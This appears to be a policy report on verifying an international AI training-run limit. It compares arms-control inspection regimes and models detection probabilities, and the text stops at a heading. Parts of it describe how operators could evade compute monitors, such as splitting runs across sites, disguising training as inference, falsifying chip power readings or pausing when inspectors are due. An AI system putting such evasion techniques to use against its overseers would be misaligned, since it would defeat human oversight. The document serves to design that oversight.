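The goals match the conversion times only loosely. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have bomb parts about three weeks before the next one. The IAEA also allowed longer goals in countries where it had concluded there was no undeclared nuclear material. The 2022 edition of its glossary keeps the conversion times but describes a more flexible system, with targets set for each country.

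*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns AI researchers against confusing IAEA safeguards with arms control between rival powers. Safeguards check that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. Under an arms-control treaty, the parties check each other and negotiate what to look for and how closely. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be arms control, so its deadline for detection would be negotiable, but the IAEA's method could still help the negotiators calculate one.

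Applying the method to AI would mean assuming that the violator already has a working cluster, tested software and prepared data, so the conversion time would be the length of the run. A cluster that can finish a forbidden run in 29 days is roughly comparable to material that a state could turn into bomb parts within a month. The nuclear table has no category comparable to a cluster that can finish the run in 2.3 days.

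Breakout time applies the same idea to a whole state. It usually means the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb with the material and centrifuges it already has. The American government estimated that the 2015 deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. That made the deal's slow procedures easier to accept, since even the 89 days from a first request for access to renewed sanctions would fit within a year. Negotiators of an AI agreement could try to make forbidden runs take longer, as well as speeding up inspections.

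### Adding up the delays

For inspectors to stop a run before it ends, the delays have to satisfy

s + n + a + r < D

Here D is the length of the run, s is the time from its start until someone requests an inspection, n is the time needed for notice, travel and access, a is the time inspectors need to establish what the chips are doing, and r is the time a government needs to respond. If the goal were to protect the weights from copying, D would have to be the time until the first useful copy leaves the site.

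The Chemical Weapons Convention's limit of 120 hours makes n equal to five days. For a 29-day run, that leaves 24 days for suspicion, analysis and response. If inspectors use the full 84 hours the convention allows on site and the response takes a week, a state must request the inspection by the middle of day 14. For a 90-day run, the request could wait until day 75. A 2.3-day run would end more than two days before the inspectors got in, even if a state requested the inspection the moment the run began.

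The time governments take to respond is the hardest delay to estimate. Gan cites an American assessment of the START nuclear treaty that separated collecting information from judging how much the cheating mattered and having countermeasures ready in time. If governments start judging and preparing only after the inspectors report, a week is an optimistic estimate. The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025 but did not vote to report it to the Security Council until September 2026, a delay longer than any known frontier run. Such delays are a reason to agree on consequences in advance, as Daley proposes.

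### Inspections at random

Inspectors can reduce s by visiting without waiting for anyone to become suspicious. Suppose they visit a cluster at random times, at an average rate of r visits a day, and recognise any training run they find. (From here on, r is the rate of visits.) The chance that no visit falls within a period of x days is exp(−rx), so the chance that inspectors catch a run of D days is

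P = 1 − exp(−r(D − n))

The formula subtracts the notice period n because a visit announced in the last n days of the run comes too late, and an operator who receives notice before starting can postpone the run. If n is longer than D, P is zero. The table applies the formula to an average of one visit every 30 days. It also gives the average gap between visits needed to catch 90% of runs, which is a high detection probability in the IAEA's glossary.

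| Length of run | Chance of a catch, no notice | Chance of a catch, five days' notice | Gap between visits for 90%, no notice | Gap between visits for 90%, five days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 days | 0.07 | 0 | 1 day | No gap is short enough |
| 11 days | 0.31 | 0.18 | 4.8 days | 2.6 days |
| 29 days | 0.62 | 0.55 | 12.6 days | 10.4 days |
| 90 days | 0.95 | 0.94 | 39 days | 37 days |

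Five days' notice hardly matters for a 90-day run, but it makes a 2.3-day run impossible to catch. For runs of about a month, how often inspectors visit matters more than how much notice they give. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows at most two routine inspections a year at a Schedule 2 plant, and at that rate inspectors would have a 15% chance of catching a 29-day run even if they gave no notice.

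These figures favour the inspectors in two ways. They assume that the operator keeps training after receiving notice, but it could switch the chips to other work until the inspectors leave, and inspectors would then need stored logs to find the run. They also assume that inspectors in a data centre can detect a forbidden run, which Wasil and colleagues think would probably require chips that record their own activity.

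In the table, a run also counts as caught if inspectors arrive on its last day. To stop the run, they must arrive early enough to leave time for the analysis and the response. With five days of notice, three and a half days of inspection and a week for the response, only visits announced in the first 13.5 days of a 29-day run are early enough. At one visit a month, the chance of stopping the run falls to 0.36.

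### How many visits that would take

Larger clusters can finish a forbidden run faster, so inspectors should visit them more often. With 10,000 chips, a run of 10^26 operations takes 289 days, and about three random visits a year would catch it with 90% probability. With 100,000 chips, inspectors would need 29 visits a year for the same probability.

If visits are in proportion to each cluster's computing power, the number needed depends only on how many forbidden runs the world's chips could complete in a year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the rate assumed for the 29-day run, together they could complete about 2,550 runs of 10^26 operations a year. A 90% chance of catching a run requires an average of 2.3 visits per run, or about 5,900 visits a year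 in total. That is around twice the IAEA's annual number of verification activities, which is ambitious but not absurd.

A lower threshold requires many more visits. The strict training limits in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A limit of 10^25 would require about 59,000 visits a year, and the lowest limit, 10^24 in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would require about 590,000. Occasional visits could not enforce a limit that low, and the draft instead relies on gathering chips into monitored facilities.

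Visiting data centres in proportion to their size also deals with one form of evasion. Scher and Thiergart point out that a violator could split a large run across several smaller data centres that look innocent. Splitting a 29-day run across four sites of 100,000 chips would shorten it to about a week, but together the four sites would receive four times as many visits as one site. The chance of a catch stays at 90%, as long as inspectors can recognise a quarter of a run at a single site.

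Giving notice of inspections removes this protection. At the same rate of visits, five days' notice reduces the chance of catching the run at a single site from 90% to 85%. If the operator splits the run across four sites, the chance drops to 51%, because five days is most of the week that each site is in use.

The 90% target is open to argument. Daley expects disputes over how large a hidden run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability, and he thinks governments will have to settle them politically. He recalls that in the test-ban debates, opponents stressed that a nuclear explosion could be muffled in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but they made the most favourable assumptions about how well it would work. Opponents of an AI treaty could use the 2.3-day run in the same way. That run would take about 1.25 million H100s' worth of chips on one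 job, so a treaty that missed it might still stop most violators.

### When the violator chooses the moment

A violator can time a run to avoid inspectors, and a branch of game theory called inspection games studies how inspectors should respond. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (Diamond, 1982) showed how to randomise a fixed number of inspections when the inspected party can't see them happen. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) compares that case with one in which the violator can see the inspections.

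Suppose inspectors can make one visit during a year and are certain to discover any violation at the end of the year. If the violator must choose a starting date in advance, the best random timing of the visit limits the average delay before detection to 1/e of the year, or about 134 days. If the violator can decide during the year, knowing whether the visit has happened, the delay rises to half the year and inspectors gain nothing by randomising. A visit fixed at mid-year gives the same delay, because a violator who starts on the first day or just after the visit goes undetected for about six months.

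Inspections routed through governments belong to the second case, because the government receives the notice and escorts the team home. Avenhaus and Krieger associate unobservable inspections with instruments and remote surveillance.

The average delay is the wrong measure for a training run, though, because a run has an end. Avenhaus and Krieger also discuss games with a "critical time", which they trace to the IAEA's conversion times. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) defines it as the longest inspectors can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to meet its objectives. For a forbidden run, the critical time could be the length of the run.

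If the critical time is known, regular visits can work better than random ones. Inspecting every 28 days would catch every 29-day run with 13 visits a year, while a 90% chance of catching one with random visits would take 29. But an operator who knows the timetable could fit a shorter run between visits. If visits came every 30 days, it could start a 29-day run as the inspectors left and finish the day before they returned. It could also pause a longer run on the days when inspectors were due. Random visits at a constant average rate avoid this problem because an operator can't use one visit to predict the next. Inspectors could combine the two methods by setting a maximum gap between visits and adding others at random.

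Inspectors don't always need a high chance of catching a run to deter it. In Gan's example, a country values continued cooperation at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If it cheats and the other country finds out in time, the race resumes. If the probability of being found out in time is P, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2P, which is less than cooperation once P reaches 0.32. With monthly visits, P would be just above 0.32 for a 29-day run, after subtracting the time for notice, analysis and response, and far below it for a 2.3-day run.

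Gan chose these payoffs for illustration. At a detection probability of 0.32, 68% of secret advances would still succeed if a country tried them. Deterring a government that valued a successful advance more highly would require a higher probability of detection. The threat also depends on the other country being willing to resume the race, even though doing so costs money and may increase the danger for both.

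Frequent visits also lead to more false alarms against honest operators. The IAEA usually accepts at most a 5% risk of a false alarm when it tests its accounts for missing nuclear material. If each visit to a data centre had the same risk, an honest site visited 29 times a year would average one or two false alarms.

### Looking for the cluster instead

The main objection to these calculations is that inspectors could look for the chips, the building and the power supply, and find the cluster before it trained anything. A large data centre usually takes a year or more to plan and build. Even Colossus, which xAI set up in an existing factory in 2024, took 122 days by the company's account, longer than any of the six largest training runs on Epoch's list.

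Searches for secret sites work well when the sites are large. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, largely because of their cooling equipment. In one test, automated image analysis found every data centre above that size in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units much like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Production records also help. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a closer search.

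A deliberately hidden cluster is harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Whether such a site matters depends on the compute limit. A site with 10,000 chips would need most of a year for a run of 10^26 operations but only 2.9 days for one of 10^24. A 1,000-chip site, which satellites would probably miss, could finish the smaller run in a month.

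The objection is weakest for a lawful cluster that everyone knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten treat finding hidden capacity and keeping known sites within the rules as separate problems, and a long construction time helps only with the first. The New Carlisle data centre took years to plan and build, which gave other governments ample warning that it would exist, but they would get no such warning if its owner switched the chips from serving customers to a forbidden four-day training run. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could also blur the difference between training a model and using one.

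As training methods improve, a cluster that was too small to matter when inspectors first counted its chips may also become able to train a dangerous model without any new construction. A treaty that lowered its limit in response would suddenly cover many more sites.

Rules about how data centres are built could give inspectors more time. Training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than answering customers' questions does. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on those connections a promising way to block training while allowing data centres to serve customers, partly because the limits seem harder to fake than measurements of chip activity. An owner who wanted to train would first have to rewire the site, which takes time and is easier to notice than a change of software. Without the limits, the owner of a lawful cluster could start a forbidden run with a few commands,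 and inspectors would have only from that point to detect it. But Scher and Thiergart also list many drawbacks, and methods that spread training across distant machines would make the limits less effective.

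## Inspectors with standing access

Inspectors who already work at a site don't have to give notice or travel there, so they would be present from the first hour if the owner of a lawful cluster switched it to a forbidden run. Governments have granted this kind of standing direct access several times, mostly for nuclear and chemical weapons. The best-documented case is a missile factory in Russia, where American inspectors lived beside the gate from 1988 to 2009.

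### Thirty Americans at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These included the SS-20, which the Soviet Union had assembled at a plant in the closed city of Votkinsk. The plant was still making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two were easy to confuse because they had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. But the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres long, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official American history of the inspections.

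The treaty let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at the plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. In return, the Soviet Union could keep 30 at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile.

The first 24 Americans started work on 2 July 1988. The treaty kept them out of the plant itself, so they watched the main exit from a compound 50 yards away and patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter. Four of them were on duty at a time, and Soviet escorts attended every measurement, according to *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, another part of the same history. The checks at the gate worked like this:

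1. The Soviet side declared any shipment large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile before it reached the gate.
2. The inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle. If it was too small or too light, they let it go.
3. If a large vehicle supposedly carried no missile, the Soviet side had to show that nothing inside was one.
4. If it carried a permitted missile, the inspectors could measure the canister and X-ray it to check the stages.
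5. Eight times a year, they could choose a canister and have it opened.

The fourth step took almost 21 months to start working. Soviet engineers had to put up the building for the X-ray machine, and Soviet officials had to approve its documents and procedures. American experts declared it ready in January 1990, but Soviet officials then raised questions about X-ray safety and the storage of the recordings. On 1 March, a railcar came out carrying a missile, and the American commander asked to scan it. The Soviet side refused, and the railcar sat in the American compound while the two governments argued. On 9 March, Soviet officials took it away, and two more missiles left the same day without a scan.

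The inspectors had no power to hold a train. The commander declared that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and used his right to have a canister opened. The American secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedures, and the machine was in use by the end of the month.

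The residents did much better here than inspectors who had to ask for access in North Korea or Iran. They reported the refusal the day it happened, fell back on their measuring equipment, and had the dispute settled within a month. But some training runs take less than a month. Someone could still have found a few extra missiles in Russia later, while a developer that kept inspectors from its logs for a month could have finished a model and copied it.

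Standing access also needed ongoing diplomacy. The commission that settled questions about the INF Treaty met 26 times in 13 years and made 16 amendments to its inspection rules, according to International Information Programs, a US State Department office.

### How the residents lost their place

Both sides kept their inspectors in place for the full 13 years. In May 2001, each still had 30 people at the other's plant, according to Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001). Monitoring under the treaty ended at midnight on 31 May, as the parties had agreed the previous December, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*.

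The Americans stayed at Votkinsk because a second treaty, START, allowed it. START also gave Russia the right to watch a missile plant in Promontory, Utah, according to the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency fact sheet *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*. That right ended in April 2001, after the United States stopped making the missile assembled there. After the Russian inspectors left Magna at the end of May, only the Americans were still watching a factory in the other country.

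As START was about to expire, RIA Novosti (2009), a Russian state news agency, quoted a source close to the talks who said that Russia wanted US monitoring at Votkinsk to end because its own inspectors had not had a similar post since 2001. The Americans left when the treaty expired on 5 December 2009.

Obama administration officials said they had inherited the decision. Paula DeSutter, who had run arms-control verification under President Bush, answered that her side had not planned to limit missiles, so it had no need to count each one, according to The Washington Times (2009). Obama's negotiators did want to limit missiles, so in her view they should have kept the inspectors. By the same reasoning, a treaty that limits each training run needs a way to see each run, but occasional counts might be enough for a treaty that limits only the total number of chips.

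The next treaty, New START, had no resident inspectors. Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new missile left Votkinsk, and each side could make up to 18 inspection visits a year. The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Critics worried most about mobile missiles. One Republican aide told The Washington Times, "You can't count mobile missiles from space." The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* compares the two treaties' rules for these missiles.

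Reciprocity should be easier with AI, since the United States and China each run large clusters that the other could watch. It could still fail if one of them moved its training to a third country or fell so far behind that the other saw no point in watching.

### Nuclear inspectors who stay, and those who arrive unannounced

The IAEA keeps inspectors around the clock at large reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium. Its right to do so comes from the safeguards agreement that each state signs. The standard agreement limits inspection at such a plant to 30 × √E person-days a year, where E is the number of kilograms of plutonium that pass through the plant each year. Japan planned its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kilograms a year, which puts the limit at almost 2,700 person-days, or about seven inspectors every day.

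The Japanese government still approves each inspector by name before the first visit. It may also send officials along, but they are not allowed to delay the inspectors. Its own nuclear inspectors work beside the IAEA's and share a laboratory with them at the plant.

Inspectors who are always on site still cannot learn everything. If the measurements at a plant of Rokkasho's size were off by 1%, the error would be 80 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. In 2003, Japan reported that an older plant at Tokai had produced 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected since the 1970s, although the IAEA had inspected it throughout. Waste and radioactive decay explained most of the gap. Resident inspectors at a data centre would have a similar problem, because they could see that the chips were busy without knowing what they were computing.

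At plants that make reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium, the IAEA uses short-notice random inspections instead. The operator records each day's shipments and receipts so that it can't change the record later, and holds the material for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive at random times to compare the material with the record. A few visits can therefore test the whole year's records, as long as the operator can't guess when inspectors will come.

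Inspectors can get in quickly when the terms are agreed beforehand. In 1983, six countries with centrifuge technology for enriching uranium agreed that inspectors could enter the halls of centrifuge plants within two hours of asking. The government approves the inspectors in advance and keeps an escort ready at all times.

Standing access would suit data centres because an operator could stop a forbidden run on two hours' notice but would still have to show its records. An AI treaty could require operators to record each day's work and keep the records and saved weights until the inspection period had passed.

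### Euratom's right of entry

Inspectors of the European Commission have the strongest right of access in any of these systems. Six European countries signed the Euratom Treaty in 1957 to set up a common nuclear market. Article 81 of the treaty lets the Commission send inspectors into any member state to check that nuclear material is used as declared. The Commission consults the government before an inspector's first assignment in the country, but not before later ones. After showing credentials, the inspector has access at any time to the places, records and people that deal with nuclear material. The government may ask for its officials to accompany the inspector, but they may not delay the inspector's work.

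Under Article 81, if anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission asks the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the court's approval afterwards. The national authorities must then make sure the inspectors get access.

The Commission's inspectors are its own officials, and it has stationed some of them permanently at the large reprocessing plants in France and Britain. It can also punish companies. In 1990, it put part of a fuel company in Lingen, Germany, under outside administration for four months after the company mistakenly shipped uranium to the United States.

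Two features make Euratom hard to copy. Its members accept a common court whose orders bind their governments, and no court has that authority over the United States and China. The treaty also exempts material that a state is processing for defence, so its inspectors cannot check France's weapons programme. A similar exemption in an AI treaty could cover any cluster that a government called military.

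### At the destruction sites

The OPCW also had resident inspectors wherever a state was destroying its declared chemical weapons. Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to accept inspectors and monitoring instruments at these sites. Teams worked in rotation while the destruction plants ran, so they did not need to give new notice. The government submitted its plans at least 60 days before each year of destruction, agreed on detailed arrangements for each site and paid for the inspections. The United States destroyed the last declared weapons in July 2023. By then, inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents.

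These governments wanted the inspectors to see what they were doing, since a state gets no credit for destroying weapons if nobody sees it happen. An AI developer would have the same incentive if its training run was permitted, but not if it planned a forbidden one.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Inspectors on site | Notice | What the government still does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votkinsk and Magna | INF Treaty, then START | Up to 30, outside the plant | None | Escorts, attends measurements, declares shipments |
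| Large reprocessing plants | Safeguards agreement with the IAEA | Around the clock | None while the team stays | Approves inspectors, works beside them |
| Short-notice random inspections | Safeguards agreement with the IAEA | Small visiting teams | Two hours at some plants | Approves inspectors, keeps escorts on call |
| Euratom | Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty | Commission officials, resident at the largest plants | None required | May send escorts, must enforce court orders |
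| Chemical weapons destruction | Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention | Teams in rotation | None while the team stays | Submits plans, agrees on arrangements, pays |

### Proposals for AI

Inspectors at Votkinsk could work from outside the plant because missiles were too big to leave except through the gate. A model can be sent out over a network cable, so inspectors at a data centre would need to know what was happening inside.

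*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. States would accept continuous verification there through inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, or other methods chosen by the treaty's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. If the inspectorate couldn't tell whether the chips were being used within the treaty's rules, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

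The draft prohibits runs above 10^24 operations and requires permission for runs above 10^22. The government reports each run that needs permission before it starts, giving the inspectorate the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then approve the run in writing. They may not take away storage devices or data.

This changes the timing problem, because a run without written approval breaks the rules from the start and the inspectors are already in the building. They may not be able to stop it, though. The inspectorate could order a pause, but each member of the treaty's Executive Council can veto the inspectorate's decisions. The council's first two members are the United States and China, so either could cancel an order to pause a run on its own territory. The other would at least know about the run immediately and could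 start to respond while it was still going.

Resident inspectors also take fewer staff than visits when the limit is low. Catching 90% of runs of 10^24 operations would take about 590,000 random visits a year, but the number of residents depends on the number of sites. If all 20.2 million frontier chips sat in sites of 100,000 chips, there would be about 200 sites. The first team at Votkinsk had 24 people to keep four on duty, so keeping two on duty at each site would take about 12 people per site, or 2,400 in all. That is about 24 times the OPCW's inspectorate, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues put at roughly 100.

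Hiring inspectors would be difficult because AI companies pay much more. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But matching the lower end of the industry's pay would be cheap compared with the hardware. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so a site with 100,000 of them would hold about $3.1 billion worth of chips. Twelve inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $6 million a year, or 0.2% of that. The total cost of inspectors also depends on moving small clusters into large sites, so the draft would let the inspectorate require further consolidation.

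AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes putting inspectors in laboratories as well as data centres. Under this "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to each other's frontier companies and read-only access to their messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. They would need little new equipment because companies already collect most of this information. They could also question employees and use AI agents to search the records. The article argues that inspectors could enforce rules that can't be checked by counting operations, such as limits on AI systems doing AI research by themselves.

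One objection is that inspectors would learn a company's trade secrets. The article argues that rival governments can steal most of these anyway, through hacking, bribery or staff who change jobs. But stealing is slow and uncertain, and a thief can't ask the engineers to explain what they took. Read-only access to everything would also give a foreign government's hackers a single account to attack. If the United States leads, it would have more to lose from opening its laboratories than China would. A government might accept these risks if it feared the technology more than it feared its rival, which is the situation the article considers.

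Whole-lab inspection also requires far more access than either side gave at Votkinsk, where inspectors never entered the plant. The article points out that Russian and American inspectors later counted warheads on each other's bases, but a count reveals much less than a company's code would.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, at Uppsala University, propose relying less on resident inspectors and mainly on a global monitoring network. The network would draw on electricity data, chip exports, patterns in cloud use and data that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit when something looked odd, when a state asked, or on a routine schedule at the largest sites. Using records of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties, they found that inspectors from international organisations used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by one state to another.

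The Uppsala researchers' automatic trigger for unusual computing activity would shorten the time before a request. Governments would still be involved, because national grid operators and export offices hold much of the data and someone must still let the inspectors in. The trigger would also need careful calibration, which the researchers leave to future work. Clusters change their workload for many lawful reasons, and people would soon stop taking the trigger seriously if it went off every week.

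They also disagree with the other two proposals about who should inspect, and want a new international organisation modelled on the OPCW. They note that multilateral treaties use inspectors from international organisations about ten times as often as bilateral treaties do. Bilateral treaties use the parties' own inspectors in 95% of cases, so an agreement that begins between the United States and China would more naturally start with American and Chinese inspectors. These figures show which arrangements states have been willing to sign, but not how well those arrangements worked.

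Resident inspectors would fit best under what Shih and colleagues call oversight-based verification. They also ask how to turn broad goals into specific claims that can be checked, and how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust.

### What governments are needed for

All the AI proposals would bypass governments at some point, but none could do without them entirely. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on national laws that make companies report their clusters, sales records that show who bought the chips, and police who look for hidden chips. It suggests that the US government might use its power to take private property for public use, with compensation, to move chips into monitored sites. Even Euratom inspectors depend on national authorities to get them in when they are refused entry. A resident inspector who is kept out of a room has the same problem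 as a visiting one, and under American law might still need a warrant.

Governments also have good reason to watch the inspectors. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Inspectors under the INF Treaty had the same immunity from prosecution as diplomats, so a host that caught one breaking the rules could only have the person removed. Removal may be enough when the secret is an object as large as a missile, but it would not recover a model's weights if an inspector had taken them.

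A government that takes part in an inspection is also responsible for its failure. When Soviet officials withheld the X-ray, the American government knew whom to complain to, and the two foreign ministers took it up directly. If a company alone dealt with the inspectors, its government could blame the company for a refusal and promise to investigate.

Major powers may refuse to give inspectors standing access. The Asia Society warns that talks between the United States and China on AI safety are vulnerable to concerns over access, verification and security. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* endorses the same framework of parallel discussions and actions. Parallel action is a much smaller concession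 for either country than admitting foreign inspectors to its laboratories, and may be as much as they will accept for now.

These are strong arguments for involving governments, but they don't show that a government must hear about an inspection before it begins. A government can issue the legal authority in advance, station an escort at the site, and countersign the report afterwards. Its involvement delays the inspectors only if the treaty requires a new decision before each entry.

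### Options between a visit and a residence

The Chemical Weapons Convention's five-day timetable already includes standing visas and lists of inspectors approved in advance. The INF Treaty also had both, with lists of up to 200 inspectors and 20 days to object to a name. Most of the remaining time is spent getting inspectors to the site and arguing about what they may see.

A treaty could shorten both the time inspectors take to arrive and the negotiation over access. Inspectors could live in the country or nearby, as some IAEA inspectors do, working from regional offices in Tokyo and Toronto, and each government could keep escorts on call. The two sides could also agree in advance on what inspectors may see at each declared data centre, so that they don't spend 72 hours negotiating this after inspectors arrive.

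Under the INF Treaty, inspectors visiting declared bases flew into the country before naming the site they wanted. The host then had nine hours to get them there, and the briefing could take another hour. If the same ten-hour limit applied to data centres, monthly random visits would catch about 61% of 29-day runs, compared with 62% with no notice and 55% with five days' notice. Keeping an escort on call would therefore be almost as effective as visiting without notice for runs of that length.

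Monthly visits at ten hours' notice would catch about 6% of training runs that last 2.3 days. Catching 90% of them would take a visit every 20 hours on average, and at that frequency inspectors could just as well be stationed at the site.

Any list of approved inspectors also gives the host a way to interfere. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its approval of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, who the agency said made up about a third of the core group working there. Its safeguards agreement allowed this. An AI treaty could limit how many approvals a state may withdraw in a year, or let inspectors stay until replacements arrive.

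### The sites nobody declared

Residents can watch only the sites a state has declared. At Votkinsk, they could show that no SS-20s were leaving by the gate, but they could not check other factories. In the 2010s, the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a cruise missile made by another company, Novator. By then the treaty's inspection rights had expired, and in December 2018 Russia said it would not let Americans inspect the missile, according to *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2018). The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

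The same thing has happened under other treaties. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited declared material at Iraq's main nuclear centre while Iraq worked on a bomb in other buildings on the same site. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemical weapons under OPCW supervision in 2013 and 2014, but in 2017 UN and OPCW investigators held its government responsible for a sarin attack that killed dozens of people.

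AI inspectors would look for undeclared sites by counting chips. Under the AI Frontiers proposal, they would compare chipmakers' sales records with the chips at declared sites, then check satellite images and electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for, enough to fill ten clusters of 100,000 or many smaller ones that are easier to hide.

Resident inspectors at the large sites would still slow cheating, because a violator would have to use a smaller, hidden cluster. But even 10,000 hidden chips could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues before inspectors with five days' notice got in. The draft depends on finding such clusters before they are used, and its drafters think intelligence agencies can probably locate sites of around 10,000 H100s.

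Inspectors still have to request access to a suspected undeclared site. Under the draft, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections, and its proactive decisions require consensus. If that rule applied to these approvals, the United States or China alone could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, blocking a challenge inspection takes 31 of 41 votes, and the suspected government can't vote.

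## Tests of monitoring equipment installed before a run

Even inspectors who live beside a data centre need a way to tell what its chips are computing. Equipment installed before a run could supply that information, and might let a few people watch many sites from a distance. Researchers have designed or tested four main kinds: logs kept by the chips, sensors on the power supply, recorders on the network cables, and computers that re-run a sample of the declared work. Some of this equipment could give a warning within seconds, but researchers have shown this only in experiments on a single chip. The rest would take days or months.

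### Logs kept by the chips

An early design relied on what the chips hold in memory. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system that works like this:

1. Each chip's built-in software occasionally saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory. Developers spread a large model over many chips, so each copy is a fragment of the model.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
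3. Inspectors retrieve the fragments from a random sample of chips. The developer supplies a matching transcript for each one, in coded form to protect its secrets, and the two sides check that training from that transcript would have produced the fragment.
4. Countries that make chips track where they go, so that an owner can't keep some of them out of the sample.

The sample can be small. If 1% of the chips at a large site took part in a forbidden run, 230 chips chosen at random would include at least one of them with 90% probability. If 10% took part, 22 chips would be enough.

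Inspectors could use these logs to find violations from "the past few months". An 11-day wait like the one at Douma would do little harm to the logs, but a delay like the eight months that Iran kept inspectors out of one site might outlast them. The system also has no alarm, so nobody learns of the run until inspectors read the chips, and by then the owner may have a finished model. Shavit assumes a violator who will cheat only if it can still appear to comply, so the system would do less to restrain a government that wanted the model more than it feared exposure.

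Short runs are also harder to find in these logs. If each chip saved a copy once a week, a run of 2.3 days would appear in the logs of only about a third of the chips that took part, so inspectors would need to sample three times as many chips.

Shavit offered his design as a list of problems to solve and warned that many chips already sold lack the security features it needs. Later designs add hardware. For example, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a separate processor, in a secure enclosure next to the AI chip, that could keep logs and count the operations of several chips working together. The count could trigger a warning during the run when it passed a compute threshold. Manufacturers would have to build these parts into new chips or fit them to old ones.

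Chips already measure their own power use, temperature and clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari found this year that such readings, taken once a second, can identify the training of language models with about 98% accuracy when the owner is honest. But the owner's software collects the readings, so the owner could send false ones.

### Sensors on the power supply

A sensor outside the chip avoids that weakness because the owner doesn't control it. It can distinguish training from inference, the computing a finished model does to answer questions, by the current the chip draws. Only training updates the weights, and during an update the current drops briefly because the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory.

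Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a later version of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of computing unrelated to AI. On recordings from models left out of its training data, a classifier told training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy.

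The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They trained a classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. It detected the hardest one between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time when they added a rule to detect the drop in current.

The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also cut training speed by 28% to 69%. If a frontier run slowed by the same amount, 29 days of training would take about 40 to 94 days, which would give even slow inspectors more time. But these were short tests on one chip, and a determined government might find disguises that slow training less.

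### Kimpson's test

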